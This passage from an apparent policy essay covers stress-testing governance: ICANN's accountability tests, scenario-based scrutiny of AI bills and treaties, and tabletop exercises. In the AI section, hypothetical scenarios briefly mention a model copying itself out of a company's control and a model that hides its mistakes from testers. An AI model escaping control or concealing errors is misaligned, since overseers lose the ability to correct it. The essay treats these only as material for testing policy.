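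The drafters also warned that the new rules might not be enough in eight other tests. Tests 5 to 9 concern an industry slump, a general financial crisis, a contract lawsuit, a technology that competes with domain names, and major fraud. Tests 3, 4 and 20 concern an antitrust suit, new legislation, and a court order against a new domain. Better bylaws can do little about most of these events because they can't replace lost revenue or overrule a court.

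The people who gave these verdicts had also written the rules and needed good results to get the proposal approved. In a July email, DelBianco (2015) mentioned the tests that the group had used to conclude that its own measures met the government's requirements. He had proposed the method, belonged to the group that ran the tests, and was now using the results to support the proposal. The Commerce Department, the board and the public could add scenarios and criticise the answers, but no independent examiner graded them.

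In the chat log in ICANN's *CCWG ACCT Meeting #13 (17 February)* (2015), several members asked whether they were agreeing that a scenario was a problem or that the suggested remedy would solve it. One member, Eric Brunner-Williams, complained that the group couldn't treat the scenarios as thought exercises and also sign off on what business representatives had written. Testers could avoid this confusion by holding separate votes on the scenario and the remedy.

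Still, the drafters were fairly candid, publishing one outright failure and many doubts when they had good reason to report success. The bigger weakness is that by "adequate" they usually meant that somebody would have the means to challenge ICANN. Twelve of the 18 adequate verdicts rely at least partly on independent review, and others rely on the five groups acting together. If either worked badly in practice, many verdicts would be wrong at once.

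### The community's powers in use

The American contract ended on 30 September 2016. For the next few years, according to Domain Incite's *ICANN refuses to release more info on .org deal*, the Empowered Community did little except approve board appointments and the budget. It has never dismissed the board.

However, a power can restrain people even when no one uses it. ICANN's board wanted to be able to enforce contract terms restricting the content of some new domains, but it believed the bylaws would have to change first because they bar it from policing content. Domain Incite's *GNSO mulls lawyering up over auction fund dispute* reported little sign that the board could win the three votes it needed from the five groups. Tests 10 and 24 were about this kind of expansion of ICANN's mission, and here the new limits on that mission seem to have worked as the drafters intended.

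### The sale of .org

The biggest public dispute was over the Internet Society's plan to sell the organisation that runs .org. The Internet Society, a nonprofit, had agreed to a price of $1.13 billion with Ethos Capital, a private equity firm. Many charities use .org addresses, and they feared that the new owner would put profit first. ICANN had to decide whether to allow the transfer. In test 25, another organisation takes over ICANN itself, but none of the tests covered a little-known buyer taking over a major domain that ICANN had entrusted to a nonprofit.

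One of the five groups invoked its new right to inspect ICANN's documents, the first time any of them had publicly done so, but ICANN refused to release more information. California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, had more success. ICANN (2020) announced in January that his office, which supervises charities in the state, had asked for information about the sale.

On 15 April, the day before ICANN's board was due to discuss the deal, Becerra urged ICANN to reject it (Murphy, 2020, *As ICANN meets to decide .org's fate, California AG says billion-dollar deal*). His letter objected that little was known about Ethos and its subsidiaries. *ICANN delays .org sale again after scathing letter from California AG* (IPS News) reports that he was also concerned about the $300 million of debt the buyer planned to put on the registry, and thought ICANN might no longer be responding to its stakeholders'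 needs. ICANN postponed its decision to 4 May, and Gizmodo cited a report that the letter had unnerved ICANN. On 30 April the board refused to approve the sale.

The timing suggests that the attorney general mattered more than any of the community's new powers, though the board might have refused anyway because charities and internet users were campaigning hard against the deal. The drafters may have underestimated him. They had listed his authority over nonprofits among the existing safeguards in tests 10, 16, 22 and 24, but had judged those safeguards inadequate without the American contract.

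They did help keep him in a position to act. In test 15, ICANN leaves a country to escape legal claims there. The drafters responded by requiring the community's consent before the board could change ICANN's articles of incorporation, which establish it as a California nonprofit. Nobody tried to move ICANN during the .org dispute, so that protection remains untested.

### Eleven years without a standing panel

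Since April 2013, before the stress tests began, the bylaws have required reviewers for each case to come from a standing panel of trained experts. *ICANN names its Supreme Court judges* (Murphy, 2024) describes how slowly ICANN met this requirement. ICANN started work on the panel in January 2018 but did not announce the seven people who would nominate its members until February 2022 (ICANN, 2022). It named the first 12 panellists in September 2024, more than 11 years after the bylaw and eight years after the handover.

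Reviews continued in the meantime, with each side helping to choose the reviewers, but the missing panel made cases slower and more complicated. Three companies that had applied to run a .hotel domain sued ICANN in 2020, arguing that it had promised these safeguards as a condition of its independence and then failed to provide them. CircleID's *ICANN Accountability Without gTLD Remedies Is Just Documentation* also criticizes the results of reviews, pointing out that applicants have won their cases without getting the domains they wanted.

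Test 22 covered the delay in general terms, because a board that doesn't set up a required panel is failing to comply with its bylaws. But one of the remedies in that test is independent review, the procedure the delay had weakened. The panel was already overdue when the drafters wrote the test, which could easily have alerted them to the problem. If they had rechecked the 12 "adequate" verdicts that relied on reviews, assuming the panel still didn't exist, they might have added a deadline or named someone else to appoint its members if ICANN didn't.

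### The postponed reviews

Before 2016, an agreement with the Commerce Department committed ICANN to periodic reviews of its own performance. Either side could cancel the agreement with 120 days' notice, and in Test 14 one of them does. The drafters proposed moving the reviews into the bylaws and letting the community veto changes to them, and they judged this adequate.

The most important of these reviews covers accountability and transparency, and the bylaws require it every five years. The third ended in 2020. The board postponed the fourth by a year in 2024, then put it off indefinitely in May 2025 and set up a "review of reviews" instead. According to Murphy, ICANN had not yet carried out all the recommendations from the previous review, and the board wanted the community to rethink what it should review and how. The board had a fair case, since most of the people who conduct such reviews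 are volunteers with other jobs.

The At-Large Advisory Committee (ALAC), which represents ordinary internet users, thought the postponement broke the bylaws. In June 2025 it became the first of the five groups to try to start a joint request for reconsideration. It needed support from two of the other four groups within 21 days. The Empowered Community Administration (2025), which handles such petitions, certified that none of them had supported the petition.

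In May 2026 the board approved an amendment that formally paused the reviews, and the committee tried to block it. According to ALAC's *Rejection Action Petition Notice* (2026), the pause could last 27 months. The next accountability review would then take about a year, so its recommendations might not arrive until September 2029, more than nine years after the last ones. Again no other group supported the petition, and the Empowered Community Administration's *Rejection Process Termination Notice* (2026) ended the process on 9 June. Jonathan Zuck, who had signed the petition as the committee's chair, was one of the termination notice's five signatories. He had also volunteered in the stress-test group in 2015.

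This is close to what the drafters had imagined in test 14. They foresaw that the board might want to change the reviews, and the community did get the veto they had proposed. But the veto depended on several groups wanting to use it. The other groups may have agreed with the board, or they may have been too busy or indifferent to respond. The body for internet addresses asked its members whether to support the 2026 petition, and AFRINIC's *Follow-up Notice to the RIR Community* reports that nobody wrote in favour. BTW Media's *The Empowered Community That Is Not a Member* notes that the petition failed for lack of allies, before any tribunal had considered its merits.

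The drafters had come across this weakness in test 32, where several groups choose not to take part in the community's decisions. They noted that the community couldn't reach its voting thresholds with fewer than three participants, but concluded only that ICANN's model of shared governance would survive. If they had combined this test with test 14, they would have seen that the board could suspend the reviews as long as most of the groups stayed silent. They could then have let a single group send a clear breach of the bylaws to independent review at ICANN's expense.

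The dispute isn't over. In November 2026, Domain Brief's *Eine ICANN-Arbeitsgruppe will die Überprüfungen auf zwei feste Formate reduzieren* described a new draft from the group conducting the review of reviews. The draft proposes an accountability review every five years and a review of ICANN's whole structure every 15. It would also end the separate periodic reviews of the individual groups, which a pilot programme of "continuous improvement" has replaced for now. Comments are open until 22 December, and the final report is due by March 2027. Tests 33 and 34, on capture from within and barriers to newcomers, listed the reviews of individual groups among the safeguards, so both tests should be run again before anyone adopts the new system.

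## Written scenarios as tests of AI bills and treaties

ICANN's testers could trace their scenarios through draft rules, but many proposals for governing AI consist only of principles, such as international cooperation or independent testing, and have no clauses to check. The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has a method that works at this earlier stage. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a detailed story about how AI might develop.

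### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends writing a plausible story in which a proposed policy makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that every actor has already done what best serves its interests. If a government in the story passes up an obvious advantage, the writer has to explain why or change the plot. If the plot stops working, the policy probably needs revising.

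A pre-mortem starts from failure and looks for causes, whereas scenario scrutiny starts from success and looks for the steps that lead there. If nobody can write such a story, the policy has a serious problem. But a good story isn't enough to justify a policy. The group compares it to the blueprint a building firm submits with a bid, which helps the client reject unrealistic plans but doesn't guarantee the firm the contract.

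The method is meant to expose several kinds of weakness. One is the "applause light", an appeal to values that nobody opposes. Someone might call for "democratic, multinational" development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work people can, but be unable to describe what that would involve. Another is a bad analogy, such as relying on retraining because governments retrained workers after earlier waves of automation. Retraining won't help much if AI soon learns the new jobs too. A third is an incomplete plan, such as "beat China in an AGI race", which doesn't cover what happens after the race. The writer Gwern asked what the United States would do with a one-year lead. It could sabotage the Chinese programme, license the technology to China or just enjoy the economic growth.

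Proposals can also rely on people ignoring their own interests. A treaty's designer may forget that countries that would otherwise be racing will probably look for ways to break it. A policy may also fail to address the main problem. In *AI 2027*, an American company has a system that speeds up its research fiftyfold but may not be safe, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. A law making developers pay for harm might have prevented some risky releases earlier, but it would hardly affect the company's decision whether to continue. The group accepts that such a law could matter more if the main danger were criminals misusing AI. For a modest policy like this, the group suggests finding a story in which the policy makes a difference, then asking how contrived the plot had to be.

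The group's best example comes from writing its own scenario, in which the United States and China agreed to pause AI development before either had an AI that could program better than any person. While writing it, the group realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology to verify compliance, and that much of this technology didn't exist. Earlier in the story, they added a crash programme to develop it, and they also changed their real policy priorities.

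They had found a flaw and fixed it, but the fix was unusually easy because they were revising their own story and didn't need anyone else's agreement. The crash programme needs the same scrutiny, since someone has to pay for it and both governments have to trust the equipment it produces. The group has since published a scenario called *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Lawfare presented as an example of the method. It has also published tentative ideas for American regulation in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*.

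A reader objected that the equilibrium test fails when leaders act on ego or whim. The group does allow scenarios in which people act against their interests, as long as the writer gives a reason. Anyone testing a charter should include such people freely, because a hostile successor may be vindictive as well as ambitious.

### Scenarios by critics and supporters

Neil Chilson, a lawyer and former senior official at the US Federal Trade Commission, opposed California's AI bill SB 1047. The bill required developers of very large models to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms". In *Red Teaming AI Legislation*, he used two scenarios to look for ways to abuse the bill.

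The first scenario is set in 2030. A security company checks its software with a tool that relies partly on a large AI model. The tool misses an error, and an update stops millions of computers from starting. The damage comes to $400 million, below the bill's threshold of $500 million. But the bill also covers grave harms of "comparable severity", so an ambitious prosecutor uses that clause against the model's developer, which has the most money. The prosecutor then treats the accident itself as evidence that the developer was careless.

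In the second scenario, the officials enforcing the law want to stop AI development altogether. Under an earlier draft, they could easily have claimed that training had to wait until they accepted a developer's safety filing. The later wording made this harder, but they could still open an investigation and ask a court to halt development until the investigation ended.

A court might have rejected the prosecutor's reading, since a $500 million threshold means little if $400 million also counts. Still, Chilson had found a real ambiguity that legislators could have removed with a short amendment. They had already dropped criminal penalties, developers' fees and a proposed regulatory division from the bill. According to Chilson, many of the amendments dealt with concerns that supporters had dismissed as fanciful. He published his scenarios after those changes, shortly before the final votes,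 and he reports no change to the bill that resulted from them. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024, so no prosecutor tried the argument.

*The Frontier Scenario*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, imagines a year at a fictional company, Unicorn AI, under an act based on the group's own blueprint of August 2026. Unicorn must notify the government 45 days before it starts using a new model internally. Government evaluators then have 30 days to test the model without its safeguards. They find that it is better at cyberattacks than Unicorn's own tests suggested, and that it crosses a danger threshold in the safety framework Unicorn had filed. An examiner gives the company seven days to respond. Unicorn halts internal use, adds safeguards and repeats its tests, and the matter is resolved within weeks.

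Everyone in this story cooperates. Unicorn has just raised a large sum and has powerful competitors, so it would have good reason to dispute the finding or write a vaguer framework next time. The government also has enough skilled evaluators, and nobody uses the act's strongest power, an emergency order. The story therefore explains the blueprint well but hardly tests it, and the group reports no change to the blueprint as a result of the story.

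Writing out a timetable revealed a choice to let Unicorn go ahead if the evaluators find nothing in 30 days, so a shortage of evaluators would let dangerous models through. The evaluators can ask for more time if they have good cause, but the story doesn't specify who decides.

Reviewers can also find gaps like this by reading a proposal closely, without a scenario. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's policy framework described how federal law would override state law in much more detail than the danger thresholds, the methods of measurement or the bodies that would do the assessments.

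Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty by a tentative supporter of such a project. The draft is specific enough to test, though it is a design rather than a story. Nine founding countries would set up an organisation modelled on Intelsat, the international satellite body. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders would hold 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that agree not to train the most advanced models themselves, and the remaining 23% would be for sale. Only countries could vote, in proportion to their equity. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

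If companies buy the entire 23%, only 77% of the equity carries votes, and the American share of those votes is 52 ÷ 77, or 67.5%. If the two-thirds rule counts only equity that carries votes, the United States can meet it alone. The only remaining check would be the requirement that five other founders agree. The treaty therefore has to define whether the rule means two thirds of all equity or two thirds of the equity that carries votes.

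Forethought considered that the United States might seize the project once it had succeeded. The proposed safeguards include kill switches in the data centres, which the leaders of all the founding countries could use. The project would also encrypt each model and divide it among the nine founders, six of which would be needed to unlock it. But any four could then keep it locked, and if each leader could use the kill switches alone, one hostile new leader could shut everything down. Forethought published the design as work in progress that it didn't plan to pursue, and reports no revisions prompted by a test.

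Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, proposes that an independent panel with changing members choose the scenarios, rather than critics or supporters. In one possible scenario, a model copies itself out of a company's control but fails to improve itself, so nobody is sure how dangerous it is. AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a dated plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. A public registry would compare the plans for gaps, and companies might forfeit a bond if they failed to act as promised.

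The filings would also be evidence of what people foresaw and when. Mengesha warns that organisations might file impressive plans they can't carry out, and that companies or officials might capture the panel. The registry is only a proposal, so it hasn't tested or changed any bills.

### Three questions for Amodei's proposal

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for American legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a general pause but wants to slow AI development enough to make it safe. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises the main powers the outline proposes. Government agencies, or outside testers they license, would test the most advanced models. The government could block a model's training as well as its release. Evaluators would work inside the companies, as bank examiners do, and an agency could stop models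 that became too capable without matching safeguards. Parekh thinks this comes close to requiring a licence to train.

According to Parekh, companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

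Amodei calls the proposal an early outline, so a bill would have to supply many of the rules. The answers to the three questions below are the writer's own analysis.

A succession scenario tests what happens if the official who can block training resigns and the successor doesn't want to block anything. This matters most if only one agency can block training. Politico obtained an earlier draft bill by Anthropic in October, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reported that it would effectively have made the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model. If the new law does the same, the scenario could have the president appoint a commerce secretary who thinks every delay helps China.

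Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secretive decisions. That would help a company blocked out of spite, which could challenge the order in court, but it would do much less about a secretary who never blocked anyone. Since the Supreme Court's ruling in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), American courts have presumed that they can't review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. The October draft also allowed a block only if a model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Thresholds that high would give the secretary an excuse not to act, such as an estimate that the damage would be only $900 million.

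Amodei's outline provides a partial backup by letting states pass stricter laws and injured people sue. Mowshowitz (2026) supports both in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but lawsuits usually come after the harm. A stronger fix would ban any model above a threshold until the agency certifies it. If the secretary then failed to act, every such model would stay banned, so the fix would replace the succession failure with a deadlock.

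One scenario for testing a bill's vulnerability to capture is set four years after the law passes, when the licensed testers have approved every model. The most likely explanation is that the companies chose and paid them. Anthropic's June 2026 framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would have developers engage the independent evaluators themselves. If a bill kept that arrangement, a company could replace a strict tester with a lenient one. Chilson's list of further scenarios for SB 1047 includes an auditor who wants to follow the letter of the law and keep the client happy.

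*Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) criticised Amodei's September proposal for comparing voluntary monitoring to bank supervision, which works only because serious government penalties back it. The power to block training partly answers this criticism, but that power is useless if testers never report a problem.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms in India* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment that suggests a fix. Factories in Gujarat normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. A bill could likewise have the agency assign and pay AI testers. Companies would then have more reason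 to influence the agency, so the succession question would matter even more.

Suppose that on day 80 of a 90-day wait, testers find that the new model sometimes hides its mistakes. The company disputes the result, and the agency can't decide in the ten days left. As with Hall's proposed 90-day delay, a bill would have to specify whether the company can go ahead on day 91 or must keep waiting for the agency.

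A government shutdown could cause the same problem without any disagreement. The shutdown in autumn 2025 lasted 43 days, nearly half of a 90-day wait and more than two thirds of a 60-day one. Drafters could pause the waiting period while the agency was closed, but politicians could then delay a company by refusing to fund the agency. A safer rule might let the agency extend the wait once, by 30 days, if it gave written reasons. After that, the company could proceed unless the agency issued an order that the company could appeal.

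If the wait applies only to "significantly" more capable models, the company might also avoid it completely by improving its models in many small steps, none of which counts as significant. To prevent this, the law could compare each model with the last one that went through the wait.

### Do stories mislead their readers?

A detailed story can make an unlikely event seem likely. Psychologists call this the simulation heuristic, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges the danger. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman describe a study of professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The second group's typical estimate was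 about three times as high, even though its event was one of the ways the first could happen and so couldn't be more likely.

Policy stories are full of details, and each one makes the whole story less likely. If a story has ten steps, each with a 90% chance of following from the last, it has only about a 35% chance of happening. Readers may still find it more convincing than a bare prediction, because each step explains the next.

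Imagining an event can change how likely people think it is. In John Carroll's *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978), people who imagined Jimmy Carter winning the 1976 presidential election thought his victory more likely than did people who imagined Gerald Ford winning. The effect can reverse when the event is hard to imagine. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues found in 1985 that people who tried to imagine catching a disease with vague, unfamiliar symptoms thought they were less likely to catch it. People may likewise underestimate the risk of capture, because a committee that gradually stops objecting is harder to picture than a founder who storms a board meeting.

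These distortions matter less when drafters are searching for gaps, because the search doesn't need probabilities. When drafters choose which gaps to repair, they could ask for probability estimates from people who have seen only a short description of the event.

A single story can also keep people from thinking about other possibilities. The AI Futures Project calls this perhaps the biggest risk of the method, and writes several scenarios with different starting points to reduce it. Some evidence suggests that this helps. Edward Hirt and Keith Markman's *Multiple Explanation* (1995) found that people were less biased towards an outcome they had explained if they also explained another plausible one.

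However, using several stories can lead drafters to overestimate how likely each one is. Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports that when experts worked through many possible futures for countries such as Canada, each future came to seem more likely, and their probabilities added up to well over 100%. Drafters who use several stories should check that their probability estimates are consistent. Several one-page stories are still probably more useful than a single long one, because they cover more possibilities and each has fewer persuasive details.

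The most serious objection is that authors choose stories that suit their views. Chilson distrusts regulators, and his scenarios feature an ambitious prosecutor and officials who hate AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants more regulation, and its story has competent examiners and a company that gives in within a week. The scenarios are useful, but neither author had much reason to look for failures that would embarrass their own side.

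Possible remedies include Mengesha's independent panel and ICANN's practice of accepting scenarios from outsiders. A cheaper one would be to have opponents continue each other's stories. Chilson could continue the story of Unicorn's year from the morning the examiner's letter arrives, and Americans for Responsible Innovation could write the developer's defence against the prosecutor in Chilson's story. The AI Futures Project runs a role-playing exercise in which each participant pursues one actor's goals, so no single author controls the plot.

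## Tabletop exercises

A tabletop exercise also lets several people shape the plot. A facilitator describes an unfolding situation, and participants, in their own roles or assigned ones, discuss what they would do. Unlike the players in a war game, they aren't trying to beat each other. Hospitals, emergency services and governments often hold these exercises, partly because a group needs only a room and a few hours.

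### Building an exercise

The organisers first decide what they want to learn, because this determines whom they invite and what they ask. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025) reviews 15 studies and recommends choosing one main aim, because aims can conflict. For instance, a facilitator who is training people should help when they get stuck, but one who is assessing a plan may need to avoid intervening.

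Suppose the drafters of the invented charter have added a clause that lets the safety committee withdraw its approval of a released model "on receiving evidence of serious danger". They want to know whether the committee could do this within a day. The exercise needs a committee chair, a head of safety, the company's lawyer and an engineer who can switch the model off. If one is missing, the others will have to guess what that person could do. Because the charter isn't in force yet, the drafters must find stand-ins for the committee, preferably people who have held similar posts.

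The facilitator describes the opening situation. It is 6 p.m. on a Friday, three days after a release, and a tester has just got the model to explain how to disable a water plant. At set times, the facilitator adds new information, which exercise designers call an "inject". At 8 p.m. a journalist phones, at 9 p.m. a committee member resigns, and at 11 p.m. the largest customer asks for a promise that the service will continue. After each inject, the facilitator asks for a decision. "Do you switch the model off now?" is a better question than "What are the main considerations?", which people can answer with generalities.

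The participants discuss what went wrong as soon as the exercise ends, and sometimes again a few weeks later, when they have had time to reflect. The organisers then write a report that lists the problems and who should deal with them.

Dausey, Buehler and Lurie (2007), in *Designing and conducting tabletop exercises to assess public health preparedness*, drew lessons from 31 exercises with American health departments. They advise organisers to start from problems that earlier exercises exposed, such as unclear roles, and then choose the scenario. They noticed that participants' willingness to make mistakes depended on who else was in the group, and suggest putting people of similar rank in the same small group. A junior lawyer who is unwilling to criticise a founder in a pre-mortem will probably be unwilling to do so in a tabletop exercise too.

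### Waiting for each other, and playing to win

In the invented exercise, the chair might say she is waiting for a safety report, because the committee acts on reports. The head of safety might reply that he put the test result in a shared folder hours ago and is waiting for her to call a meeting. Both have a reasonable interpretation of "receiving evidence", and each thinks the other must act. Someone working through the clause alone could easily have adopted one interpretation without noticing the other, and judged the clause adequate. The drafters can fix the clause by specifying who must call the meeting and by when.

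Officials in the Cook Islands had a similar problem when they tested a newly drafted pandemic plan. *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* describes the scenario, in which influenza spread from cats to people overseas and reached the islands before there was a vaccine. Participants struggled to work out whether animal health or human health authorities would coordinate the early response. They had time to settle this because the plan was new and the outbreak was hypothetical.

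Tabletops are much worse at exposing bad faith. A chief executive who wants the committee to shrink will promise, in front of its chair, to nominate a replacement at once. A stand-in with nothing to gain will usually behave sensibly too, because participants come to solve the facilitator's problem and aren't rewarded for finding the weakest clause. In the second draft of the invented charter, the chief executive could take control by letting three doubters' terms expire. A cooperative group would be unlikely to discover this, since nobody in the room needs the committee to approve anything.

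The organisers can write bad faith into an inject by announcing, for example, that the chief executive has nominated nobody for six months. But they must think of the trick themselves, so the exercise will show how well the participants respond to it but won't reveal any trick the organisers missed.

### RAND's European exercises

The research institute RAND developed three tabletop sessions on AI with the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian institute Mila, and ran them with senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members during a cyber crisis (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*).

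The crisis concerned FlowGPT, a fictional advanced model that criminals were using for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded its developer. In the first of two turns, the officials had some leverage over the developer. The second turn introduced an open-weight rival, which anyone could download and run. It was as capable as FlowGPT and had few safeguards, so restraining FlowGPT's developer would no longer have stopped the attacks. Charter testers use the same technique when they choose a second disturbance that removes the safeguard their first verdict relied on.

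Shamir and colleagues write that six issues dominated the discussions, although they list seven. RAND doesn't classify them by type of governance failure, but two involve dependence that can lead to capture. One was how to deal with a national champion. Because the state had sponsored FlowGPT's developer, ministers who acted against it would have had to admit their own mistake and accept the economic cost. The other was how to manage risks that nobody could reliably measure. The government had no trustworthy way to evaluate the model, so it relied on assessments that the developer volunteered and might have slanted. The invented safety committee has the same weakness, since it reads reports by the chief executive's staff. Neither issue amounts to full capture, because the developer didn't control the cabinet.

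Two more issues resemble deadlock. The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They also had to decide whether to share intelligence only with trusted allies or more widely, even with potential adversaries, and found international negotiations too slow for the crisis. These delays helped whoever preferred the default outcome, in this case the attackers, even though no veto or missing quorum caused them.

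The remaining three issues were policy questions: how to prevent the misuse of open-weight models, how to protect critical infrastructure, and how to use the crisis to win support for lasting improvements. None of the seven issues concerned succession.

The three sessions used the same scenario, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems. RAND's scenario made the state the developer's sponsor, which any group of ministers would have had to discuss. The argument over the threshold is more informative because it shows that experienced officials can lose time even when they all want to stop the attacks.

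Participants wanted governments to agree on thresholds in advance, build their own capacity to evaluate models, and use public funding and procurement to get more information from developers. A bill could include all three, but its drafters would still have to examine who appoints the government's evaluators and test what happens when a developer doesn't need public money.

RAND has also run exercises about the American government. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a "robot insurgency" scenario, in which participants played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council and recommended a response. These exercises, too, test what a government would do in an emergency, not who should control an AI company.

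### The AI companies' own exercises

*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October 2026 that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were also privately working through what might follow an AI catastrophe. The executives thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cut off banking, internet access or even power and water. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that its teams discuss a range of scenarios and said the company doesn't treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

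The executives worry mainly about how the public and politicians would react. Their planners assume that Democrats, strengthened by the midterm elections, would try to shut AI down quickly. They also assume that Congress might lack the expertise to respond well and that slowing AI construction could damage the economy. The companies want to influence the laws that politicians would turn to after a disaster. According to Curi, the planning therefore focuses mainly on educating members of Congress.

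No public evidence shows that these exercises test who governs the companies. Curi mentions no scenario about a board, a trustee or a successor. The companies may have run such scenarios in private, but outsiders have no results to examine and so no basis for counting the exercises as tests of either company's charter.

OpenAI also took part in an earlier government exercise that focused on operations. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) describes a four-hour session at Microsoft's offices in Virginia, where more than 50 AI experts from governments and companies explored how to share information about threats. The organisers didn't disclose what incident they simulated.

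The companies could easily add a governance test to their disaster exercises. Curi expects a catastrophe to turn the public further against AI leaders, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. One inject could have the chief executive resign on the second day, and the next could have the directors split over a replacement. The participants would have to work out who was in charge while the attack continued. To test a hostile successor, the organisers could then give that role to somebody with private instructions to weaken the safety rules, although this would be a step towards a war game.

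### What reviews have measured

Researchers have studied exercises most closely in health care and public health. Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues (2026), in *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness*, found 13 studies of tabletops about emergencies with many casualties, covering the care that people receive before they reach hospital. They classified the outcomes on a standard scale for evaluating training, to which they added a level for performance during the exercise:

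| What the researchers measured | Studies (out of 13) |
|---|---|
| Participants' reactions to the exercise | 10 |
| What participants learned | 10 |
| Performance during the exercise | 8 |
| Behaviour afterwards | 2 |
| Results for organisations or patients | 3 |

Each study could count at several levels, but most of the evidence concerns whether participants valued the exercise, learned something from it or performed well during it. Research on pre-mortems has a similar weakness, because much of it measures confidence.

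Chambers and colleagues also found little research on whether exercises improve performance in real emergencies. Only six of their 15 studies reported enough detail to meet more than half of the quality criteria, and many relied on the reflections of people who had designed the exercise and so, like ICANN's drafters, were judging their own work.

Training matters less for a draft charter, because the participants may never hold the posts it creates. The drafters need to know whether exercises find real flaws and whether anyone fixes them. The Covid-19 pandemic offers better evidence on both points, because many governments had recorded their weaknesses before it began.

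*Assessing public health preparedness and response in the European Union* compared ten lessons that the European Commission drew from Covid-19 with recommendations from earlier exercises. Eight resembled earlier recommendations, some from as early as 2005. *Simulation exercises and after action reviews* likewise reports that problems described in documents from 2016 to 2019, including poor coordination and inadequate infection control, reappeared during the pandemic.

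Some of these matches are too loose to count as foresight. One of the European lessons was that preparedness "needs constant investment, scrutiny and review", which is true of preparing for almost any emergency. British records allow a stricter comparison because they list specific tasks and what happened to them.

### Cygnus, Alice and the tasks nobody finished

In February 2016, British health officials held Exercise Alice, about an outbreak of MERS, a deadly coronavirus disease. The imaginary outbreak grew from three patients to 50 confirmed cases. The participants discussed South Korea's real outbreak of 2015, in which the authorities had quarantined about 17,000 people, and agreed on 12 actions. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* found that the Department of Health was responsible for assigning these actions but did not do so. Officials completed some of them at least partly,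 but never finished a briefing paper on South Korea or a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation.

Exercise Cygnus, in October 2016, was much larger than an ordinary tabletop. More than 950 people took part over three days, including representatives of 13 government departments, the health service and six prisons. The exercise centred on four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis centre. The scenario began in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that affected up to half the population and caused between 200,000 and 400,000 excess deaths. The organisers concluded that Britain's plans, policies and capability were "currently not sufficient" for a severe pandemic, and recorded 22 lessons. In June 2020, work on 14 of them was still incomplete.

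How officials lost track of these lessons would make a good charter scenario. In February 2017 a committee of ministers discussed pandemic influenza without mentioning the main conclusion of Cygnus. It set up a new Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to do the work and never met again. The board's plan left out three things the ministers had asked for: considering whether non-essential workers should stay at home, preparing for different kinds of pandemic, and studying more radical ways to control transmission. Officials later moved to planning for a no-deal Brexit, and the board didn't meet for a year from November 2018.

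Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that he had found the arrangements reassuring because there was a structure to carry out the work. The equivalent board in Wales seems to have decided to wait for the British board to update the national strategy, but the British board had stopped meeting. Northern Ireland had no functioning Executive, its devolved government, between 2017 and 2020. A tester looking for deadlocks and vacancies would have found several here, but Cygnus tested the response to influenza, not the bodies that would later have to act on its lessons.

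The inquiry's evidence separates the flaws that officials found and left in from those the exercises missed:

| Weakness | Work before Covid-19 | Position when Covid-19 arrived | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little spare capacity in health and social care | Cygnus exposed it | Planning in England unfinished | Found and left in |
| No plan for quarantining large numbers | Participants in Alice asked for a comparison of options | Comparison unfinished | Found and left in |
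| Gaps in emergency law | The board planned a bill after Cygnus | Draft bill finished | Found and fixed |
| No system for mass testing and contact tracing | No exercise tried it at pandemic scale | Governments had to build one from scratch | Missed at that scale |
| No plan for lockdowns | No exercise tested one | Officials improvised | Missed |
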